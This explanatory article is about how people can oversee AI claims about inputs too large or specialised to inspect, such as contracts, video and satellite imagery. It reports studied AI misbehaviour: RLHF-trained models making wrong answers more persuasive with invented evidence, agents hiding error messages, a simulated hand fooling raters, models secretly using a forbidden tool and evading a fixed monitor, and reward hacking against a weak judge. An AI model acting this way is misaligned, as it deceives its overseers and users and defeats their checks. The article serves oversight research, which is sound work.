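# Overseeing AI claims about inputs that are costly for people to inspect

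## Why some claims cost more to check than to make

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check the work of AI systems that are faster or more capable than they are. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the problem of a weak verifier who must check what a more powerful system has computed. In one example, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) goes through hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers, for each law, whether the company broke it. An expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but Guan and colleagues consider that unreasonably expensive, especially if the reading yields only one correction to train the model on.

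The records in this example are the input, the material that a claim is about. An input can also be a recording, an archive of satellite images, a sensor log or a program's source code. The overseer is the person, or the process acting for a person, that decides whether to accept the claim. Inspection cost is the time, skill or money the overseer would need to examine enough of the input to determine whether the claim is true. The problem arises when the model has processed the whole input, the overseer has not, and the inspection cost exceeds the time, skill or money the overseer has.

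Claims about long inputs tend to cost more to check than to make, because a model can now read them far more cheaply than a person can. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), a junior lawyer's review of one contract cost about $74, and the fastest model's cost about 2 cents. If a lawyer checks the model's work by doing the review again, that check also costs about $74. In other kinds of work, checking is often the quicker part. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. It also lists tasks where the two take about equally long, such as following someone else's data-processing program, and tasks where checking takes longer, such as verifying every statement in an essay.

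### Size, playing time and skill

A long contract is costly to inspect because of its size. In *CUAD*, a dataset of 510 commercial contracts in which law students and lawyers marked 41 kinds of clause, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) assumed that review takes five to ten minutes a page and costs $500 an hour. At that rate, reading a 300-page contract once takes 25 to 50 hours and costs $12,500 to $25,000. But on average only about 0.25% of a contract was relevant to a given kind of clause, which is less than one page in 300.

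Checking a recording is slow because someone has to play it, whereas a reader can skim a text or search it for a word. If a model reports that nobody entered a warehouse over a weekend, the claim covers 48 hours of video from each camera, and a viewer at double speed still needs 24 hours per camera. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an article on military targeting software from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Some drones filmed around the clock, and nobody reviewed any of the footage.

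Checking a claim about a radar image takes specialised skill. Imaging radar builds a picture from microwave echoes, so tall structures seem to lean towards the sensor and metal objects flare. The whole image may fit on one screen, but an untrained person can study it for an hour and still not know whether a bright smudge is a truck. The overseer has to pay for training or hire someone who already has it. Inputs that require skill are often large as well. Contracts, for example, can be long, and the law students who labelled them for Hendrycks and colleagues first went through 70 to 100 hours of training.

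Satellites can collect images much faster than people can inspect them. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through the images its satellites collect in a day. CSIS gives no method for the estimate, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude, but a rough calculation suggests it is plausible. A company presentation by Wyand (2022), in *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, put Maxar's capacity at 3.8 million square kilometres of imagery a day. To cover that in 85 years of 250 working days, the analyst would have to inspect about 180 square kilometres a day, roughly the area of Washington, D.C. At 30 centimetres to the pixel, that leaves about half a minute for each full screen. The backlog has probably grown since. In a question-and-answer session reported by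 the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the head of Maxar Intelligence said that new satellites would raise capacity to more than 6 million square kilometres a day, which would take the analyst about 130 years at the same pace.

Looking at all of the day's imagery would take 85 years. An overseer who wants to know whether a certain ship lay at a certain berth can look at one image for a minute, but checking the model's claim that the ship appears nowhere in the imagery could take up to the full 85 years.

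### Looking versus reasoning

An overseer could usually settle the claims considered here by looking at the right place in the input. Checking them takes a lot of work because that place is hard to find or because there are too many places to look at. Other claims are hard to check because the overseer can't understand the material. For example, a person who cannot follow a mathematical proof gains little from having every page of it.

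In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge which of the possible answers to a question was right. In one group of tasks, a strong model had an article that the judge could not see. In another group, which included mathematics and logic, both models had the same information, but the judge was worse at reasoning. Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, helped judges who lacked the article but gave mixed results on the other tasks, so results from one kind of task are weak evidence about the other.

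Kenton and colleagues also object that hiding an article handicaps the judge artificially, since future AI systems will probably outdo people in reasoning as well as in reading. That seems right as a criticism of using hidden-article experiments to test oversight in general. It applies less to long inputs, because a lawyer with 300 pages to read and one free afternoon is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the article.

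Looking and reasoning are not always easy to separate. Someone without training can look at the right patch of a radar image and still not understand it. The evidence may also be in several places. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, compared non-disclosure agreements with a fixed list of 17 statements, such as one saying that the recipient may share information with employees. In 28% of the pairs where the agreement supported or contradicted the statement, the evidence was in separate passages, sometimes pages apart.

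### Four kinds of claim about one contract

How much an overseer must read depends heavily on what the model claims. Suppose a model has read a 300-page supply contract and reports the following.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: "Clause 14 allows the buyer to terminate." | Reading clause 14 | Reading clause 14 |
| Absence: "No clause allows the buyer to terminate." | Reading all 300 pages | One clause that does |
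| Count or total: "The buyer owes 23 payments, $4.1 million in all." | Checking all 23, and reading the rest to rule out a 24th | One payment missed, invented or misread |
| Summary: "The buyer's main risks are late delivery and currency losses." | Reading all 300 pages and judging what matters | One serious risk left out |

Only the existence claim can be checked with a single evidence pointer, a reference from a claim to the place in the input said to support it. The overseer turns to clause 14 and reads it, which takes five or ten minutes at the rate Hendrycks and colleagues assumed. The pointer establishes only what clause 14 says. Contracts often state a general rule in one place and an exception in another, and Koreeda and Manning found exceptions outside the passage that they modify in 7% of their pairs and in 44% of the agreements. Many claims that look like existence claims therefore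 include an absence claim. If the model had written "the buyer may terminate", the overseer would need to know both that clause 14 grants the right and that nothing on page 240 takes it away.

Clients often pay lawyers to confirm that something is absent from a contract. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, companies often spend hundreds of thousands of dollars per deal on having lawyers make sure that the contracts impose no problematic obligations. Pointing to a passage cannot show that such obligations are absent. Koreeda and Manning's annotators marked the supporting passages when an agreement confirmed or contradicted a statement, but had nothing to mark when the agreement did not mention the matter.

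Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Absence Is Evidence* that "not found" justifies "no" only when the evidence is complete for some scope and that scope contains everything the question asks about. In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the whole conference justifies a "no", but the top 20 search results or a complete index of the main track alone would not, even if all three lists showed the same titles. In the supply contract, a careful search of the main body cannot rule out a right to terminate if the schedules at the back could also grant one.

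Models often fail to make this distinction. Min and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence did not justify it. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. When the type of source was the only sign that the evidence was partial, no model answered correctly more than 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts. Larger models may do better, but an overseer who reads "no such clause" in a model's answer still needs to know which pages the model covered.

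Models also wrongly report clauses as absent when they are given the whole contract. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the 510 CUAD contracts, asking about each of 41 kinds of clause. The models missed 4.5% to 18% of the clauses that were there, and reported a clause in 7.7% to 19.1% of the cases where there was none. The model that missed the fewest clauses invented the most, and vice versa. The paper's accuracy figures imply that a typical contract contained about a third of the clause types, so roughly 3% to 8% of the "not present" answers were wrong. An overseer can catch an invented clause by following the model's pointer to it, but a missed clause comes with no pointer.

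Claims about counts and totals combine existence claims with an absence claim. Twenty-three pointers can show that the buyer owes at least 23 payments, but ruling out a 24th is an absence claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the answers it rests on are wrong. An overseer can spot-check a robust result by fully checking a chosen part and judging the rest by it. If the result depends on every item, the overseer has to check every item. "Most of the payments fall due within 30 days" is robust if 20 of the 23 do, since a few misreadings would not change the conclusion. The exact total of $4.1 million is not robust. Absence claims are among the least robust, because a single clause anywhere in the 300 pages would make one false.

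A summary can still mislead by omission when an overseer has followed a pointer for each sentence and found every one correct, because it implies that nothing important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this with AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, and had models score each note against the transcript. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the check. When the error was a removed fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text to point at.

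Summaries are also hard to check because people and models can disagree about what belongs in one. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how much each medical detail mattered, the grades agreed barely better than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was higher, at 0.66, with a written rubric, though that test used a different pair of models and a different set of details. So to check the claim about the buyer's main risks, the overseer needs a standard for what counts as "main" as well as the 300 pages.

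### Human ratings, false acceptance and the QuALITY test

The effort needed to inspect an input matters during training as well as in use. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters lack the time or resources to inspect the input, an answer can win their approval without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training in this situation makes wrong answers more convincing.

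The natural measure for such a test is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that the overseer accepts as right. Suppose a model makes 200 claims, of which 40 are wrong, and the overseer accepts 10 of the 40. The false acceptance rate is 25%. An overseer who accepted all 200 would be right 80% of the time but have a false acceptance rate of 100%, so accuracy alone can make a careless check look good. Papers often call this measure the false positive rate. Yadav and Gurugubelli use that term for a model that reports a clause the contract lacks, so their figures measure the model's errors, not an overseer's.

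Many oversight experiments use a reading test called *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 stories and articles. The passages average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 4,000 words. The question writers read each passage in full. The researchers then tested every question on people who had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. The hard half of the test consists of the questions that most of these hurried readers got wrong. Readers without a time limit answered 93.5% of all questions correctly, and 89.1% of the hard ones.

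The large gap between hurried and unhurried readers makes QuALITY convenient for studying oversight. Researchers know the right answers and can create an overseer who has not fully inspected the input. Kenton and colleagues hid the passage from the judge, which saw only the question, two possible answers, and the other models' arguments and quotes. Wen and colleagues instead limited the overseer's time to between 3 and 10 minutes.

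The questions also roughly fit the description of a claim that a reader could settle by finding the right place in the text. For the hard questions, raters said that a sentence or two of context was enough about 19% of the time, that a long paragraph or two was enough 55% of the time, and that at least a third of the passage was needed 26% of the time. These figures are rough because the raters agreed poorly with one another. A 300-page contract at 500 words a page is nearly forty times as long as a QuALITY passage. Every question also has a correct answer among four options, so results on the test are weak evidence about open-ended claims that something is absent, totals and summaries.

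## Training on ratings from people who saw only part of the input

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, which fooled some raters into giving it good ratings. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the video to make depth easier to judge.

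The raters knew what a grasp looks like and rated honestly, but they couldn't tell from the video how far the hand was from the ball. The researchers could fix this easily because they knew what information was missing. But someone who rates an answer about a 300-page contract after reading 20 pages doesn't know which of the other 280 matter.

### What the training maximises

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF does when raters see only part of the input. The paper separates the state, which is everything that happened, from the observation, which is the part the rater sees. If a software agent runs commands on a computer, the state includes every command and its result, but the observation may be just a log file. Different states can produce the same observation. One real example in the paper is ChatGPT's web browsing in 2023, when users could rate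 an answer thumbs up or down without seeing the pages the model had read.

The rater uses the observation to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each thing that could have happened. The believed value is the average value of these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Lang and colleagues assume that a rater comparing two attempts prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the first attempt's believed value minus the second's, and β is how consistently the rater picks the attempt with the higher believed value. The probability is 50% when the believed values are equal and approaches 100% as d grows.

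Standard RLHF software assumes that the rater saw everything when making these choices. Given enough comparisons, it therefore recovers the believed value of each attempt, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, and uses it as the true value. The next stage of training searches for the behaviour with the highest average believed value. This stage doesn't reward improvements that the rater cannot see, and it rewards an improvement in appearance alone as much as a real one. Lang and colleagues show that the same happens under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on the comparisons without building a separate model of the ratings.

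### An installer that can hide its error messages

In one scenario from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent is asked to install graphics software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can skip the installation, run it normally, or run it with a setting that suppresses error messages. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 points to the user, and a skipped installation is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −8, because the user goes on to rely on broken software. A normal installation is then worth 3 points on average (half of 10 plus half of −4), and one that hides any errors is worth 1.

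The rater can interpret a success message or an error message correctly. A log with no message is ambiguous, because the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, a log with no message looks worth −2 points. Hiding errors then looks worth 4 points (half of 10 plus half of −2), which is more than the normal installation.

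| What the agent does | True average value | Believed value if a silent log suggests a 25% chance of hidden failure | Believed value at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Installs normally | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The best-looking choice changes at 50%, where a silent log looks as bad as an error message. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their version and then trained simulated agents, which switched from hiding errors to installing normally at exactly that threshold.

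A more suspicious rater would prevent the hidden errors here, but suspicion can also lead training to favour the wrong choice. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. A normal attempt is then worth −2.6 on average, so the agent should skip it. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure would value the skipped installation at −7.2, so training would favour the attempt.

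### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained policy (the model's way of behaving) with the truly best one. An outcome's overestimation error is the amount by which its believed value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its believed value falls short. A policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors are taken over everything it does.

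A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher believed value than the best policy. Hiding errors in front of the 25% rater is an example. A hidden failure looks worth −2 but is really worth −8. This 6-point overestimate occurs half the time, so the average error is 3 points. The normal installation has no such error. The definition does not require intent, so a policy that training found by trial and error counts as deceptive if it scores well by causing overestimates.

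Overjustification is the reverse problem, in which the model gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. A policy overjustifies if both its average underestimation error and its true value are lower than those of the best policy. One example is the agent that attempts a hopeless installation in front of a suspicious rater. Lang and colleagues also describe a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but uses the whole hour to explain the work in more detail. With a long input, a model might overjustify by including so many quotations in its answer that the reader has no time left to use it.

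Their main theorem concerns cases where training and true value disagree, so that the truly best policy does not have the highest believed value and the policy with the highest believed value is not truly best. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

1. For any policy, believed value minus true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error.
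2. The trained policy has a higher believed value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy.
3. The difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.
4. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its believed value is also higher. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true value is lower.

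*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the rater's error in the model's favour must grow by at least as much as the true value falls. In the installer example, the error grows by 3 points and the true value falls by 2.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it does not show how often training conflicts with true value or how much harm follows. It also assumes that the state fully determines what the rater sees and that training has unlimited comparisons. Training must find the policy with the highest believed value, which real training only approaches, and raters must choose according to the formula above. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as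 bad.

For raters to be wrong on average, they must also not know how the model behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew that the agent always suppresses errors would read every silent log as a failure, and the average believed value would equal the true one. Raters rarely know a new model's behaviour that well, and it keeps changing during training.

Lang and colleagues' theory has two limits that matter for claims about documents and recordings. First, it leaves out the case in which the model itself tells the rater what happened, which is the normal case when a model reports on an input. The theory could count the model's answer as part of the state, but the rater's belief would then depend on how much the rater trusts the model. Second, *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback given after the consequences have played out, points out that the theory counts value only within the interaction, so it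 leaves out later harm to a user who acts on a bad answer.

### Modelling what the rater believes

If developers knew what each rater believed had happened, they could apply the rating to that event. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the robot hand. A rater approves of a video in which the hand is only in front of the ball. If the developers know the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can conclude that the rater values grasping and reward grasping from then on.

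Lang and colleagues compared standard training with training that accounts for the rater's beliefs. They used four simulated settings and an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training did not find the truly best action in any setting. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the fourth setting, the agent still hid errors because the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings depend only on an average of the values the rater places on the two kinds of success. A rater who thinks the two are equally likely might value both at 10 points, or might value a normal success at 0 and one with suppressed errors at 20. Either way, the rater values a success message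 at 10 points on average and makes the same choices. More feedback of the same kind cannot distinguish these possibilities, and training that settled on the second would teach the agent to suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the values of outcomes that some reward function could produce and that leave every believed value the same. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. This holds in another of their scenarios, where an agent can choose to print a long log. When some ambiguity remains, modelling the rater's beliefs can lead to worse behaviour than standard training. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens even though the inferred values fit the ratings perfectly.

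The larger practical problem is that nobody assigns a probability to every possible content of a 300-page contract. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations cover, in a linear sense, every combination of features that can occur. They suggest adapting a large pretrained model to supply the features, but the paper is theoretical, and they test none of this. Lang and colleagues also mention an alternative, in which developers mix a few ratings based on full inspection with many based on partial inspection. This would make the model more likely to be penalized for hiding a failure.

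### The experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing by training two models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The base models dated from 2023, so the figures are little evidence of how large the effect is today. The design is still worth knowing because the evaluators were real people.

The first task used QuALITY questions reduced to two possible answers. The model, based on Llama-2-7B, had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B had to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

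During training, automatic rewards replaced the evaluators. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, which predict human ratings in RLHF. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots on any subject. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

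Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, using 250 problems in each task. In the reading task, 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

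| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the evaluators approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fair, but means each figure is based on only about 100 problems.

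Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Evaluators on the reading task used the full three minutes for both models, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The researchers also trained control models on true correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and the false acceptance rate rose much less.

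Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which was hard to catch even for evaluators who checked the passages against the story. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong one and made errors of logic that were harder to see.

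The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. In one example, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but recognized that the original model's program was wrong, though it passed 58.3%.

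### What the reward model and the trained model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems in the reading task that the original paper did not mention. First, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument to be scored, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but could not check it. Second, the model being trained received only about the first 500 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 89% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question.

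A model that cannot find out the right answer can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both models. This required a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

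The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because a person with limited time cannot check a long article either. They added that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that they had neither rewarded deceiving people nor asked for it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but dispute that the experiment shows how strong those incentives are in normal training.

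The criticism of the shortened stories is convincing, so the reading figures probably overstate the effect. The objection that the reward model lacked the story is weaker here, because this section is about raters who have not read the whole input. But neither experiment tests the most relevant case, which Lang and colleagues assume in their theory, where the model has read everything and the rater has not. Wen and colleagues withheld most of the story from both, and the corrected run showed all of it to both. The effect could be smaller when only the model has read everything, because a model that knows the answer can often earn approval by giving it, but such a model also knows which passages to leave out.

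Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the study's three settings and did not use human evaluators. They found that about 30% to 35% of the programming problem descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so that result remains the stronger half of the evidence.

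### Results from 2026

Two experiments from 2026 used newer models, though neither used human raters. Li and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the right answers, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The models used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases before training and in 99.7% to 100% afterwards. In 5% to 15% of cases, they also presented the tool's answer as the result of an ordinary search.

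Adding a fixed monitor, a second model that penalised apparent deception, did not reliably help. Two of the three models still used the tool almost every time, and the third used it 37% of the time. Li and colleagues found that such a monitor caught simple cases at first, but once a model produced wording that got past it, training reinforced that wording. When they trained the monitor alongside the model and let it read the full record of each task, the models stopped using the tool and answered 38% to 47% of the questions without it.

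The researchers built this temptation on purpose, so the near-100% figure shows that a hidden shortcut can take over during training but doesn't measure how often one would arise by itself. They write that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all three of their tasks, but in a role-playing task their figures show deception falling in two of the three models, in one case from 69% to 31%.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve mathematics problems. The reward came from the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This judge saw each solution in full, so it was limited by its reasoning rather than by what it had seen. In the run without debate, accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, compared with 77% for a model trained on the correct answers,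 and then declined as training continued. The reward kept rising, while the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. The researchers could see the decline because they had an answer key, but developers with only the judge's ratings would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to stop training.

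## Spot-checking: what a clean sample shows

An overseer who cannot inspect a whole input often has time to check part of a model's output properly. Suppose a model's report on a supply contract makes 40 claims. A lawyer picks five of them at random and reads enough of the contract to settle each one. The report passes if all five are right. Factories use the same method, called acceptance sampling, when they test a few items to decide whether to accept a whole batch.

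### How often a bad report passes

Let n be the number of claims in the report, f the number that are false, and b the number that the lawyer checks. The lawyer could pick C(n, b) different sets of claims, where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from n. The report passes only if every claim in the chosen set is true, and C(n − f, b) of the sets meet that condition. A random choice makes every set equally likely, so the chance that the report passes is

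C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

Suppose 2 of a report's 40 claims are false and the lawyer draws 5 at random to check. The first is true with probability 38/40. If it is, 37 of the remaining 39 are true, so the second is true with probability 37/39, and so on down to 34/36 for the fifth. Multiplying the five fractions gives 0.763, so the report passes about 76% of the time, even though the lawyer has checked an eighth of its claims.

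The formula assumes that the lawyer picks claims at random and checks them accurately. If the lawyer always checks the first five claims, the false ones may always be among the other 35. A tired lawyer may also accept a false claim even after reading the right clause.

### How much a pass is worth

The lawyer also needs to know how likely it is that a report that passed contains no false claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this the predictive value of a pass and calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the share of reports that have no false claims, and q the chance that a bad report passes. Good reports always pass, so

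predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If 50 of 100 reports are entirely correct and the other 50 each have two false claims out of 40, all 50 good reports pass the check, and so do about 38 of the bad ones. A report that passed is therefore good with probability 50/88, or 57%, so an afternoon of checking has raised the probability by only 7 percentage points from 50%. If 90 of the 100 reports had been good, a report that passed would be good with probability 92%, but the check would have added only about 2 points to the 90% already expected from the model's record.

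Whether a predictive value of 57% is enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a report makes sense only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L), where V is the gain from accepting a good report and L is the loss from accepting a bad one. If accepting a good report saves $1,000 and accepting a bad one costs $9,000, the lawyer needs a predictive value of at least 90%.

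### Long reports with few errors

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial reports they assembled from claims already labelled as supported or unsupported. For each setting they built 1,000 good reports and 1,000 bad ones, and ran 20 random checks on each. The table shows what happens with five checks when half of the reports contain two false claims. The middle two rows come from the formula.

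| Claims in the report | Bad reports that pass | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

The overall pass rate rose from 61% for reports with 10 claims to 94% for reports with 80. Someone who watched only this rate would think the reports had improved, although half were bad at every length. A model trained on such checks could raise its pass rate by padding its reports with true but trivial claims.

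The experiment used the labels as a perfect checker and sampled claims at random, so its results had to agree with the formula apart from random variation. The results don't show how errors are spread in real reports. If a model misreads one definition and therefore gets ten claims wrong, a spot-check is more likely to find an error than if the model had made a single slip.

To keep the predictive value at 80% when there are two false claims, the overseer must check 5 claims in a 10-claim report but 40 in an 80-claim report. For 90%, the overseer must check 7 and 53 claims respectively. The number of checks grows with the report's length because the chance of missing both false claims is roughly (1 − b/n)², where b/n is the share of claims checked. With a single false claim, the chance of missing it is exactly 1 − b/n, so the overseer must check three quarters of the report to have a 75%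 chance of catching it.

When the overseer checks only a small part of a report with n claims, f of them false, Bańka and Chudziak approximate the number of checks needed as (n/f) × ln(1/q), where q is now the highest pass rate for bad reports that the overseer will tolerate. Doubling the report's length doubles the number of checks if the number of errors stays the same, but hardly changes it if errors grow in proportion to length. When 5% of claims are false, about 27 checks will catch three out of four bad reports, whether the report has 1,000 claims or 10,000. Spot-checks are therefore good at exposing a model that makes many mistakes, but much worse at finding the few mistakes a good model makes.

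### The highest error rate that fits a clean sample

Sometimes an overseer can tolerate a few errors and only needs to know that they are rare. If a share e of claims is false, b random checks all come out clean with probability (1 − e)^b. This probability falls to 5% when e is about 3/b, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After b clean checks, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/b, meaning that a higher rate would produce a sample this clean less than one time in 20.

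At 95% confidence, 30 clean checks put the error rate below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%. These bounds come from the approximation 3/b, where b is the number of checks. It is poor for very small samples. After five clean checks it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, though the lawyer has learned little in either case.

If each check means reading one page, 300 checks take as long as reading a whole 300-page contract. Sampling is more useful when one sample covers a large body of work. A company that draws 300 claims at random from the 100,000 its model made in a year and finds no errors can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%. Up to 1,000 of the claims could still be wrong, and the company wouldn't know which.

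Sampling also becomes less informative as models improve. If one claim in 1,000 is false, 100 random checks will find no errors about 90% of the time, the same result that an error-free model would give. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a similar limit for calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model's error rate is e, no method can reliably detect a gap of size e with far fewer than 1/e checked answers.

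Wang also shows that a group making up 5% of the cases needs an overall sample 20 times as large. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary errors. If 5% of a model's claims concern the schedules at the back of contracts, 300 random checks will include only about 15 of those claims, and a clean result is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 20% in the schedules.

### Omissions and the discard pile

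These calculations use only the claims the model made, so they cannot detect omissions. To look for omissions, the overseer also has to sample the input.

Lawyers already use spot-checks when they search for documents. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents relevant to the case, and there can be too many to search by reading them all. People or software sort them and set aside those that seem irrelevant, which lawyers call the discard pile or null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discard pile to find the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the manual for a document-review program, calls this the "error rate of the discard pile".

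The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck fan in which the two sides disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over all the relevant emails. Under an agreed order, the plaintiff had to redo some of its production and run an elusion test, which samples the documents left out (the null set) to check for relevant ones. The null set covered documents that matched none of the search terms and documents that matched but that reviewers rejected. A test of a model's report on a long file should likewise cover pages the model never opened and pages it read but left out, since a relevant page may be in either group.

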